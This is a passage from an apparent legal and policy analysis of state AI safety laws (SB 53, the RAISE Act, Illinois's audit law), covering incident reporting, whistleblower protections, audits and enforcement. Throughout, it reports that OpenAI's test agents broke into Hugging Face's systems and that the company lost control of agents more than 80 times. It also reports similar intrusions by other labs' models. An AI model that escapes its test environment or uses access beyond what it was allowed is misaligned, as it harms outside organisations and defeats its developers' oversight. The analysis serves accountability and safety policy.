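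But the main part of the attack had begun on July 8, and OpenAI did not notice. These deadlines all depend on what the company knows. The states require large developers to describe how they identify incidents but set no minimum standard for monitoring, so a company that monitors its models poorly will also have less to report.

OpenAI's disclosure also prompted others to look for incidents. Anthropic's Kyla Guru testified at the August hearing that the company had reviewed 141,000 of its own test logs because of the incident, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). It found three cases in which its models had got into real organizations' systems. A confidential report to OES would probably not have prompted this review, since Anthropic wouldn't have seen it. Meta also disclosed incidents, and Mission Local reports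 that SB 53 didn't cover any of them.

#### What the investigators did not examine

On August 26, OpenAI published its own 37-page report, and METR and Redwood published a 91-page analysis. For the outside analysis, three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, and METR took no payment for the work (METR, 2026). The researchers had unusually deep access, receiving about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' activity, including the models' written reasoning.

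However, the researchers concentrated on July 7 to 13, and METR lists OpenAI's investigation process, its planned fixes and earlier incidents from training as out of scope. According to Mission Local, the researchers also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or whether the company acted appropriately given what it knew and when. OpenAI had noticed irregular activity as early as May.

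Those exclusions removed nearly everything relevant to a safety gate. Readers can learn in detail what the agents did, but not who at OpenAI let the tests go ahead after the warnings in May, or whether anyone objected. It would be unfair to blame the researchers, because they had no legal power to demand more and would otherwise probably have got less. Answers may have to come from California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who has announced an investigation into the hack.

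### Proposals to widen the duty

Hugging Face's chief executive called on August 3 for a law that would force AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In a LinkedIn post 18 days later, OpenAI called SB 53 an "important foundation for frontier AI safety," as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, and asked the state to amend it.

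OpenAI wants to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents, which it defines as conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also wants stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

This would address a weakness, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. But unless the Legislature also changed the definition of a critical safety incident, a company could detect another such intrusion and not have to report it to OES. OpenAI's definition is also limited to attacks on third parties, so it would leave out a model that deceived or sabotaged only its own developer. It wouldn't cover an override either. In September, OpenAI went further and urged Congress to adopt national requirements that included incident-reporting rules, as described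 in The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

Some suspect that OpenAI has a commercial motive for seeking more regulation. In an interview for *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, argued that such requirements would raise costs for smaller developers and could protect OpenAI from competition, though he added that they might still be necessary. The competition argument is weaker for incident reporting than for monitoring, because a company with no incidents would have nothing to file, and one whose model has broken into another business can afford to file a report.

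OpenAI made its request in the last days of California's legislative session, and it was unclear whether lawmakers had time to act on it. The four state bills that OpenAI backed in September covered independent safety assessments, standards for AI auditors, children's use of companion chatbots, and screening against biological threats. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation* mentions no change to incident reporting in these bills.

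CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported in September that Governor Newsom had ordered new safety rules, reviving parts of the bill he vetoed in 2024. However, an order to state agencies can't change the definitions in SB 53. On October 27, the Assembly's privacy committee held a hearing to review how the law was working. Leathley's *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (2026) reported that lawmakers questioned company executives and called for broader safeguards.

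The problem was evidently still unsolved in November, when Ziosi and colleagues listed getting the government enough information on serious incidents as one of California's remaining tasks. The Legislature's next regular session opens on December 7, 2026.

### What the annual reports can show

From January 1, 2027, OES must produce an annual report for the Legislature and the governor, with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

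The report could show the number and kinds of incidents OES reviewed and how many involved internal use, since the form includes a question about that. If the share of internal incidents rose over several years, that would be a good reason to pay more attention to what happens before launch.

OES has to remove company names, so its report can't connect an incident to a particular company's release decision. Because there are so few frontier developers, OES may have to remove much more than names. If it reviewed only one incident in a year, even a short description might identify the company to anyone who follows the news.

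A low incident count will be hard to interpret. Zero could mean that nothing serious happened, that companies failed to notice incidents, or that they decided their incidents fell below the threshold. OES reads the law as excluding the Hugging Face intrusion from the count, so the first report could show zero for a year in which three leading companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems. The section that mandates the report also doesn't require OES to include the internal-use summaries, so readers may not learn how many companies sent one.

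The state's count of incidents could also shrink if companies choose to follow a federal reporting rule instead of California's. OES may accept compliance with a federal rule that is at least as strict, even if that rule doesn't require any report to California.

New York's first annual report is due in 2028. It will also be anonymized, but the DFS office can use it to recommend changes to the RAISE Act. The office can write rules that require more reporting, including on what happened after a critical safety incident. It could use that power to ask whether the model had passed its safety review and who had approved its use.

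## Evidence from employees and outside auditors

When a company releases a model that failed its safety review, the model goes on sale just as it would have after a pass. Evidence of the override may be in a memo, a chat thread or someone's memory of a meeting. Usually only the reviewers who objected, the executive who overruled them and perhaps a lawyer know about it. The executive has little reason to tell anyone, and none of the three regimes explicitly requires the company to disclose the reviewers' dissent. An outsider therefore usually learns of an override from the reviewers or from someone with a right to read the company's records.

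People who could give this evidence may have a lot to lose. William Saunders, who had resigned from OpenAI's safety staff, told a US Senate hearing in September 2024 about agreements that threatened people's equity in the company. According to the San Francisco Public Press, a local news organization, he testified that people who refused to sign would lose all of it. Those who signed had to promise not to criticize the company or reveal that they had signed.

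### Whom SB 53 protects, and for what

SB 53 gives its strongest protection to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The invented developer's chief scientist and the staff who run its weapons test should qualify, but it is less clear who else does. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the term could include anyone who works on information security, because the whistleblower chapter counts a theft of model weights as a critical safety incident even if the theft causes only property damage. A court could instead limit the term to the few people who work on catastrophic risk.

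A covered employee can make a protected disclosure on either of two grounds. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information shows one of the following:

- the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, resulting from a catastrophic risk
- the developer has violated SB 53, for example by not complying with its own framework

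The employee may tell the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The company may not retaliate or use a contract or policy to prevent such a disclosure. An agreement like the one Saunders described would therefore be unlawful if it stopped a covered employee from going to the attorney general.

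A large developer must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. It must give anyone who files a report monthly updates on its investigation, and share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. It doesn't have to share a report with an officer or director accused in it of wrongdoing. These rules could be important after an override, because directors who had heard only the chief executive's account of a launch would get the reviewers' account too. The process would also leave a dated record that the attorney general could later subpoena.

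The Institute for Law & AI notes that nothing explicitly bars a company from trying to identify an employee who reports anonymously through the internal channel, and anonymity is hard to keep on a small safety team. Employees need only good faith to use the channel, but they need reasonable cause to be protected against retaliation. An employee who reports an honest hunch and is then identified may therefore have no claim under SB 53.

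#### If the company retaliates

In a lawsuit, the employee must first show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the company's action, which is the ordinary civil standard. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard, that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. If the invented developer fired an evaluator three weeks after she reported an override, a critical performance review might help its defense if it was written months before her report, but not much if it was written afterward.

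A court can also order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and an appeal doesn't suspend that order. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) lists damages, injunctions and attorney's fees as the remedies. Luskin's *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (2025) objects that the law doesn't specify back pay or punitive damages, which will probably lead to more litigation. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for violating a framework. Only the employee's lawsuit would do much to deter a company with $500 million in revenue.

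### The general law covers everyone else

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency or a manager, but it doesn't cover reports of dangers that break no law. Before SB 53, it was therefore of little use against a reckless launch, which was usually legal. SB 53 made it unlawful for a developer to violate its own framework or publish a misleading system card, so any employee can now report either to the authorities and claim protection. The Institute for Law & AI considers this expansion of what employees can report to be the law's major success.

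Employees can also call the attorney general's whistleblower hotline. The Institute for Law & AI criticizes the outside channels for having no confidentiality requirements, but the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that officials must keep a hotline caller's identity confidential during their initial review. Whether they must do so after that review is less certain.

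### An evaluator told to sign off early

Suppose the hypothetical developer plans to launch its model on March 1, 2027, but its outside experts don't start their four-week test, attacking the model's safeguards, until February 19. On February 28, the tenth day of the test, a manager tells the company's safety evaluator to sign off. The evaluator, a covered employee in California, wants to tell the attorney general.

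If the framework promises four weeks of testing before any launch, her position is strong once the model is on sale, because the company has then broken its framework and therefore SB 53. She doesn't have to show that the model is dangerous, and she would keep her protection even if she was wrong, as long as her belief was reasonable. A colleague in marketing who saw the manager's message could report the same violation under the general law.

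Her legal protection is weaker on the night before the launch, when a report could do the most good. SB 53 protects a report that the developer "has violated" the law, and the developer hasn't launched anything yet. She could argue that the order to sign off was already a breach of the framework, but a court might disagree. Refusing to sign would be safer, because section 1102.5 also forbids retaliation against an employee who refuses to take part in an activity that would break the law.

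If the framework only promises "rigorous testing", launching after ten days may not break any rule, so she has to rely on the ground that the model is dangerous. If the experts have already got the model to explain how to make a biological weapon, she probably has reasonable cause to believe that it could contribute to more than 50 deaths. If they have found nothing in ten days, she knows only that the testing is unfinished, and SB 53 probably doesn't protect her. A company that cuts a test short therefore also limits the evidence an employee would need to report it safely.

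Her position would change again if the company claimed in a published system card that it had finished the test its experts were still running. That could be a materially false statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk, and any employee could report such a statement regardless of what the framework promised.

Telling a journalist is much riskier. The press isn't among SB 53's permitted recipients, and the Institute for Law & AI finds no explicit protection for going public, even when danger is imminent. The company could fire the employee for breaching confidentiality, and perhaps sue her. If she told the attorney general first and then a reporter, her first disclosure would remain protected, but the company could argue that it fired her for the second. Luskin notes that she might have another claim, because California courts allow employees to sue over firings that violate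 public policy, but relying on that after leaking documents to a newspaper would be risky.

### What the late amendments removed

Earlier drafts of SB 53 protected contractors, board members and corporate officers as well as employees. Amendments made between September 2 and 5, 2025, restricted the special protections to covered employees, according to the San Francisco Public Press. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the removal of contractors among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. Governor Newsom's working group had recommended covering contractors and third parties.

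Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise. He told the newspaper that if too many people had these protections, more might use them unfairly against companies, and that the sponsors took the companies' concerns about trade secrets seriously. But the bill already limited where people could report, which could have met the concern about trade secrets. A contractor who confidentially tells the attorney general about a skipped test reveals no more to competitors than an employee who does the same.

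Excluding contractors matters particularly for safety reviews, because companies often hire outsiders to attack their models. In the example, the outside experts know firsthand that they had 18 days left, but neither SB 53 nor the general law protects them unless they can persuade a court that they were employees. Luskin contrasts this with the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill introduced in May 2025, which would cover independent contractors and require only a good-faith report, with no minimum number of deaths.

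Under the law, an evaluator can report a broken framework before anyone is hurt. The San Francisco Public Press reported that, apart from predicted catastrophes, the law protects employees only once a safety problem has caused injury or death. That misreads the definition of a critical safety incident, which helps determine who is a covered employee, not what that employee may report. Criticism of the threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion is stronger, because few employees could estimate with any confidence whether the harm would reach it.

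In 2027, the public will get a first indication of whether anyone uses these protections. Starting January 1 of that year, California's attorney general must produce an annual report for the Legislature and the governor with anonymized, aggregated information about the disclosures from covered employees that the office has reviewed. The report doesn't have to include tips from other employees under the general law, or what the office did in response. A count of zero could therefore mean that safety reviewers had nothing to report, that they were afraid, or that the people who came forward weren't covered employees.

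### New York relies on an older law

New York's final act has no whistleblower provisions, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reported and the text of the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* confirms. In May 2025, the bill included protections for people reporting a substantial risk of critical harm, according to Whistleblower Network News' *New York’s Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* (2025). Lawmakers removed them in an amendment before the governor's rewrite.

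Employees still have some protection, because the act preserves rights under other laws. Section 740 of New York's Labor Law, which applies to all industries, forbids retaliation against someone who tells a supervisor or public body about a suspected violation (2021 amendments, quoted in Pospis Law, *Proposed Amendments to New York’s Whistleblower Law Pass Senate and Assembly*, 2021). It also covers people who reasonably believe that their employer's conduct poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, with no minimum number of deaths. The Central New York Business Journal quotes the amendments' sponsor saying they extended protection to independent contractors. Hogan Lovells' *New York Dramatically Expands Whistleblower Protection Law With Sweeping Amendments* reports that employees have two years to sue, can have a jury trial and may win punitive damages.

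On paper, the evaluator whose framework promised only "rigorous testing" would therefore be better off in New York than in California, though she would normally have to make a good-faith effort to tell her employer there before going to the authorities. But New York's law mainly covers people who work in New York, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered in California.

### The EU directive and the AI Office's channel

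Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to reports of violations of the Act. That protection was due to begin on August 2, 2026. The directive covers employees, contractors, former staff, job applicants and shareholders. It also protects relatives who might suffer retaliation at work, which the Institute for Law & AI thinks would matter in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both spouses often work in AI.

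The AI Office opened its own reporting channel in November 2025. People can report anonymously, and the Office can send them follow-up questions without learning who they are. An insider could therefore tell the Office which key company decisions to ask about, such as the chief scientist's verdict of February 28.

The directive covers breaches of EU law, not dangers in general. Because the Code is voluntary, an employee reporting an override would have to connect it to the Act's own duties, such as the duty to mitigate systemic risk. Member states apply the directive through their own employment laws. The directive could help someone at OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, but probably not an evaluator whom the parent company fires in San Francisco.

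| | Who has protection | What they can report | Telling a journalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Covered employees | A breach of SB 53, or a danger from catastrophic risk | No explicit protection |
| California's general law | All employees | A breach of law | No explicit protection |
| New York's Labor Law | Employees, former employees and contractors | A breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to the public | No explicit protection |
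| EU directive | Workers, contractors, former staff and others | A breach of EU law | Protected in limited cases, such as imminent danger or official inaction |

### Audits: dropped in two states, enacted in a third

Whistleblower rules depend on one person deciding to take a risk, whereas an auditor has to examine the company's conduct whether or not anyone complains. The outside evaluations that the EU Code requires test the model rather than the company's conduct.

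SB 53 originally required independent audits starting in 2030, but the Legislature removed that requirement before passing the bill. The RAISE Act, as introduced, would have required large developers to hire outside auditors and send annual reports to the attorney general. The final act has no audit requirement either.

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in early July 2026, requires annual independent audits. It passed the House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audits as a significant step beyond the California and New York laws, and *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) finds no equivalent in either.

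The rest of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* largely copies California's law, including its definition of a large developer and the ten subjects a framework must cover. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later. The auditor must know frontier model safety, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but may not make payment depend on the audit's result.

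### The records that would prove a gate worked

To confirm that a safety review controlled a launch, an auditor would need five records.

1. **The rule:** the framework and test plan in force when testing began, including the pass mark.
2. **Dated results:** when each test started and ended, and exactly which version of the model the testers had. OpenAI ran its two main attack campaigns for GPT-5.3-Codex on earlier models, so this can't be taken for granted.
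3. **The recommendation:** what the reviewers wrote before anyone senior edited it, including any dissent.
4. **The approval:** who approved the launch, when, what they had read, and why they departed from the recommendation if they did.
5. **The access log:** when the first customer could use the model.

The order of the dates matters as much as what the records contain. If the hypothetical developer's chief executive gave final approval on February 20 but the tests ended on February 28, the review can't have controlled the decision, even if the model later passed every test. If the approval came after a recorded pass, the company at least followed its procedure that time.

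A pass alone doesn't prove that a review is binding, so the auditor should also ask for every negative or conditional recommendation from the past year and trace what happened after each one. The best evidence of a binding review would be a delayed launch, followed by better safeguards and a second test under the same rule.

#### Can an Illinois auditor see them?

The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The act doesn't mention recommendations, approvals or access logs, but the auditor has to judge whether the company complied with its own framework. If that framework requires the chief scientist to record a pass before launch, the company would find it very hard to argue that the auditor doesn't need that record.

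A company whose framework requires no sign-off has a better argument for withholding the recommendation. The auditor could answer that the Illinois law also requires the report to assess internal controls in detail, including the "designation and empowerment" of the senior staff responsible for them. An auditor would find it hard to judge whether a safety chief has any power without seeing what happened when that person objected. That clause is probably the most useful one in the law for finding an override that the framework allows.

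Access to records doesn't help if the company never made them. The Illinois General Assembly required developers to keep the audit report for as long as a model is deployed plus five years, but didn't require them to document each release decision. If the chief executive approves a launch by telephone, the auditor may find no record of the decision. A competent auditor should report the missing record as a weakness in the company's controls, though it wouldn't prove that anyone overrode the safety review.

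Under the Illinois law, the auditor must describe any material deviation from the requirements and the reason for it. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood agreed not to examine whether OpenAI had acted appropriately, but an Illinois developer can't negotiate away the auditor's duty to report on compliance and controls. The developer can still forbid the auditor from copying documents or taking notes, which would make it harder to reconstruct a sequence of dates from hundreds of messages.

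The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It also sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. If they ask for access, the act still allows redactions. Companies can redact for reasons that include trade secrets and security, but not embarrassment. A company therefore shouldn't be able to black out that its chief executive overruled a failed test, although it could remove many of the technical details that show how serious the failure was.

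The audit will also come late. The act sets no deadline for finishing the report, so an override in January 2028 might not become public until 2029. The finding could still matter outside Illinois, because a developer will probably use much the same framework in all three states. An audit that finds a breach in Illinois may also give California's attorney general evidence of one.

Employees could tell an auditor which launch to examine, but the Illinois rules for covered employees, which otherwise follow California's closely, don't list auditors among the permitted recipients of disclosures. An amendment to the state's general Whistleblower Act may fill this gap. It protects any employee who discloses a violation of the new law in good faith, and it doesn't limit whom the employee may tell. Read literally, it would protect an evaluator who told the auditor, or even a journalist, that a developer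 had broken its framework.

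## How California and New York can enforce the duties

Under SB 53, an auditor's finding or an employee's report has legal consequences only if California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, acts on it. A watchdog group that thinks a company has broken its own framework, as The Midas Project thought OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex, can complain to him but can't itself sue for the penalty.

### What California can punish

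The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* gives four grounds for a penalty:

- failing to publish or send a required document, or producing one that doesn't meet the law's requirements
- making a false or misleading statement that the law forbids
- failing to report a critical safety incident
- failing to comply with the company's own framework

California's penalty for each violation depends on its severity and can't exceed $1 million. An earlier draft allowed up to $10 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the reduction among the changes lawmakers made to address opponents' concerns.

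Suppose the invented developer's framework requires a recorded pass before launch. The chief scientist records a fail, the chief executive launches the model on March 1, 2027, and the system card reports that the model passed. The company has broken its framework and made a false statement. Bonta could also argue that a transparency report with a false result doesn't comply with the law. The company would then face penalties for at most three violations, totaling up to $3 million, or 0.1% of its $3 billion in annual revenue.

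If the framework had allowed the chief executive to overrule the chief scientist, and the system card had been vague but true, none of the four grounds would clearly apply. The state can punish a developer for breaking a promise or making a false statement, but not for a reckless launch in itself.

A developer that redacts a published document must keep the unredacted text for five years. This duty matters to investigators, but the penalty section doesn't mention failing to keep the text. Bonta could try to argue that a redacted document doesn't comply with the law unless the company also keeps the original. That reading is strained, because the document could have complied when the company published it.

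### Three weak points in the text

#### Smaller developers owe duties but no penalties

SB 53's penalty section applies only to large frontier developers. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue is too small to qualify. It still has some duties, such as reporting critical safety incidents, but the law provides no penalty if it ignores them.

This could matter for a company that grows quickly, because the revenue test uses the previous calendar year's revenue. A start-up with $300 million in revenue in 2026 and $4 billion in 2027 would face no SB 53 penalty for anything it did in 2027.

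California's older Unfair Competition Law may partly fill this gap. It forbids "unlawful" business practices, so prosecutors can use it against a company that has broken another law. They can seek civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation and a court order to stop the practice. The California Legislature wrote into SB 53 that the act does not limit remedies under existing law, which supports using the Unfair Competition Law to enforce it. A small developer would reply that lawmakers chose to spare companies of its size, and a court might agree.

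#### Nobody knows what one violation is

SB 53 caps the penalty "per violation" but does not define a violation. In the example, the company might have broken its framework once, by launching the model on March 1, or once for each day it sold a model that had failed its review. If it withdrew the model at the end of March, the maximum penalty for breaking the framework would be $1 million under the first reading and $31 million under the second. A court could in theory count each customer as a separate violation.

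SB 53's text gives some support to both ways of counting violations. The Legislature directed courts to construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes, which favours the higher count. But the duty is to "comply with" a framework, and if the framework regulates only the decision to launch, the company made that decision once, which suggests a single violation. The Unfair Competition Law doesn't define a violation either, and California judges have settled the question case by case. Until a judge does so for SB 53, a company can't know whether the penalty for an override would be trivial or noticeable.

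#### The act creates no inspector

Under SB 53, no official has to read the frameworks, compare them with model releases or visit a developer. OES must review incident reports, but it does not have to check whether a company has filed all the required reports. The act also gives nobody a specific right to see internal test results or the minutes of a release decision.

This helps explain why Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that oversees SB 53, said at the August 2026 hearing that it was "unclear" whether anyone was complying with the law. According to Mission Local, she also said it was "no secret" that none of the companies' models had met the threshold for an incident report when the law passed. Scott Wiener, the law's author, had told KQED in July that he still thought it was strong, though he didn't consider the work finished. The law's strength is hard to judge without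 knowing whether companies comply with it.

The attorney general can still investigate, because he has general powers that don't depend on SB 53. Sections 11180 to 11191 of California's Government Code let him, as head of a state department, investigate possible violations of the laws his department enforces. Before filing a lawsuit, he can subpoena documents and testimony and send written questions. If a company refuses, he can ask a judge to order it to comply. If he suspected that an executive had overridden a safety review, he could demand the reviewers' recommendation, the executive's approval and the messages between them.

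A subpoena works well when an investigator already knows which launch to ask about, but it is a poor substitute for routine inspection, which could uncover an override that nobody had reported. A company can also withhold genuine requests for legal advice, so if it involves its lawyers heavily in release decisions, there will be more disputes with the state over which documents it can withhold.

### California's case against OpenAI

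Bonta has used these powers against OpenAI, but over testing rather than a launch. By early September 2026, he had opened an investigation into how the company's agents came to hack Hugging Face. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays POLITICO's reporting, adds that he was watching whether the wider industry complied with state laws on consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights. It does not list SB 53 among those laws.

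At the end of September, Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena, which his office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He was not satisfied with the answers, and on November 16 he sued the nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and the business, OpenAI Group PBC, in San Francisco Superior Court.

#### What the state pleads

The first page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law as the basis for the suit, but not SB 53. The public nuisance law lets officials act against conduct that endangers a whole community.

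Two of Bonta's main accusations against OpenAI closely resemble SB 53's grounds for a penalty. He alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards, having promised robust monitoring and testing environments secure enough to stop a model from breaking out. He also alleges that it "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate.

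Bonta may have chosen the older laws for several reasons. SB 53 provides for a penalty but not a court order, and he wants a judge to change how OpenAI works. State emergency officials had already concluded that the hack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, which would have made a claim about incident reporting harder to make. The "internal policies" may also fall outside OpenAI's SB 53 framework. SB 53's good-faith exception would have given OpenAI a ready defense to the claim that it misled the public.

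SB 53 could still matter if Bonta showed that OpenAI had broken its published framework. He could treat this as an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law, and could also ask for SB 53's own penalty.

#### Testing decisions and release decisions

In the complaint's introduction, the state acknowledges that OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it releases, but objects that the company deliberately leaves them out or removes them during training and testing. The state's central claim is that the hack was foreseeable because OpenAI chose to test models "it knew to be dangerous" without proper oversight.

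The case concerns an allegation that OpenAI carried on despite warnings that its precautions weren't working. That would be similar to ignoring a safety review at launch, but it happened at an earlier stage, so the case doesn't test whether a review controlled a launch. If the court holds OpenAI liable, other developers will have more reason to take pre-launch warnings seriously, since the same two laws could apply to a released model that endangers the public.

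#### How much the subpoena produced

OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) quotes Bonta describing the Hugging Face attack as "only one of 80 known incidents". This number is the most important fact the investigation has made public, and readers could not have learned it from any of the published frameworks or system cards.

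California Attorney General Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public material, blog posts and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications". According to his office, the company refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. Messages sent to people outside the company are unlikely to show who inside it argued for stopping a test, or who overruled them.

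OpenAI disputes the general picture in this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to. Both descriptions could be partly true, since a company can meet often with a regulator but hand over few documents. Now that the state has sued, it can also demand documents and sworn testimony through the ordinary court process, and a judge can settle disputes.

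#### What the state wants, and OpenAI's reply

In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports for the Associated Press that Bonta wants a court order making OpenAI change its practices, and wants the company to give up any profits from the conduct he calls risky. The complaint's title also lists civil penalties and "abatement", which means removing the nuisance. Barmann writes that the state is seeking monetary damages, but that seems to be a loose description of the penalties and profits.

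A court order matters most for safety reviews. A judge could, for example, require OpenAI to stop a test when its monitoring fails and to record who approves a restart, neither of which SB 53 requires. The California Attorney General's Office argues in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments".

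Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He told Boone that since the hack the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a way to identify when agents depart from their instructions. His first point has some merit, since Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar incidents. But it is a weak defense against the claim that OpenAI misdescribed its own precautions, because that claim depends on what OpenAI said and did.

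### The restructuring agreement

California also has leverage over OpenAI that it doesn't have over other developers. In 2025, Bonta was one of the officials who cleared the company's restructuring, in which its business became a public benefit corporation under a nonprofit foundation. In return, OpenAI signed a binding agreement with security commitments. Shopifreaks reports that these include having an internal committee review the safety and security of each model.

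A safety committee acts as a gate only if it can stop a launch. OpenAI had already stated that its board-level safety committee could delay a release. When Delaware's attorney general cleared OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, she announced that the committee could order additional safeguards or halt a release. It could do so even if the company's own risk thresholds would have allowed the release.

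That power is stronger than anything in OpenAI's published frameworks. It is also harder to remove, because OpenAI can rewrite its SB 53 framework by itself but needs a state's consent to change a binding agreement with that state.

But the committee doesn't have to use its power to halt a release. It could approve a model against its technical staff's recommendation without OpenAI breaking any promise about the committee's authority. To learn whether the committee controls launches, Bonta would need to see what it was told before each launch and whether it has ever refused approval. He is well placed to ask, and his present case doesn't seem to be built on the agreement, judging by the two laws cited on the first page of his complaint.

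### New York's standing regulator

Unlike California, New York will have a single office administer its law. The office, part of DFS, will register large developers, receive their confidential reports and write rules.

#### Registration and fees

Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the office and renew it every two years and whenever there is a material change, such as a new owner. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed, according to Morrison Foerster. Outsiders can then check whether a company accepts that the law applies to it, which is hard to find out in California.

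SB 53 has no fee like the one that pays for New York's office, so enforcement in California competes for money with the attorney general's other work.

If a company fails to file or pay, the office can fine it $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing, and can also collect what it owes. A company that ignored the rule for all of 2027 would face $365,000 in daily fines. That is a small sum for a large developer, so the risk of bad publicity is probably a stronger reason to register.

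#### What the office may demand to see

The law firm Davis Polk notes that the office can require more information in disclosure statements. Morrison Foerster describes a broader power to impose further reporting or publication duties that promote safety and transparency. Neither firm mentions an express right to enter a developer's premises or inspect its internal records.

The power to add duties could be more useful than an inspection. New York's office could require every large developer to state, for each launch, who approved it, when the safety review ended and whether any reviewer recommended against release. A company that had overridden a review would then have to disclose the override or lie to a regulator. California would need new legislation to make a rule like this, because the only regulations SB 53 authorizes OES to write concern which federal reporting rules it will accept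 in place of its own.

The office hasn't yet used this power, and it must give notice and take comments before adopting a rule. Developers will surely object that answering such questions would reveal confidential business decisions. The office could respond by collecting the answers privately, as it will with summaries of internal-use risk.

#### Penalties and a missing sanction

The office handles registration, but the attorney general brings the serious cases. In November 2026, EconoTimes reported that she had created an AI unit to bring them. She can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The 2025 version of the act set those limits at $10 million and $30 million. As in California, private citizens can't sue under the act.

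If a New York court heard the invented developer's three violations and treated the second and third as "subsequent", the maximum penalty would be $7 million, compared with $3 million in California. It isn't clear that the court would do so, because a judge might reserve the higher penalty for a company that violates the law again after losing a case.

Davis Polk also points out that New York's act forbids developers from making misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with their frameworks, but provides for enforcement only against the second kind. If a developer writes "we passed the review that our framework requires" after failing it, New York can fine the company. If it writes "this model adds no meaningful biological risk" when its chief scientist has found the opposite, the statement violates the act but carries no penalty under it. California can fine a large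 developer for either statement.

New York's attorney general might still be able to sue over the second sentence under section 63(12) of the state's Executive Law, which covers repeated or persistent fraud in business. That section also lets her issue subpoenas, so she can investigate a launch in roughly the same ways as California's attorney general.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Who can seek penalties | The attorney general | The attorney general, and the DFS office for missing statements and unpaid fees |
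| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for registration failures |
| Companies that can be fined | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
| Misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Up to $1 million | Forbidden, but no penalty in the act |
| Power to require new disclosures | None without new legislation | The DFS office, by rule |
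| How officials get internal records | General subpoena powers | General subpoena powers, plus whatever reports the DFS office requires |

### Could federal law displace the state laws?

Congress could pass a statute that preempts both states' laws, replacing them with federal law on the same subject, but it has not done so. A comprehensive AI bill was before Congress when California sued OpenAI, and Barmann notes that it had not passed despite support from OpenAI and Anthropic.

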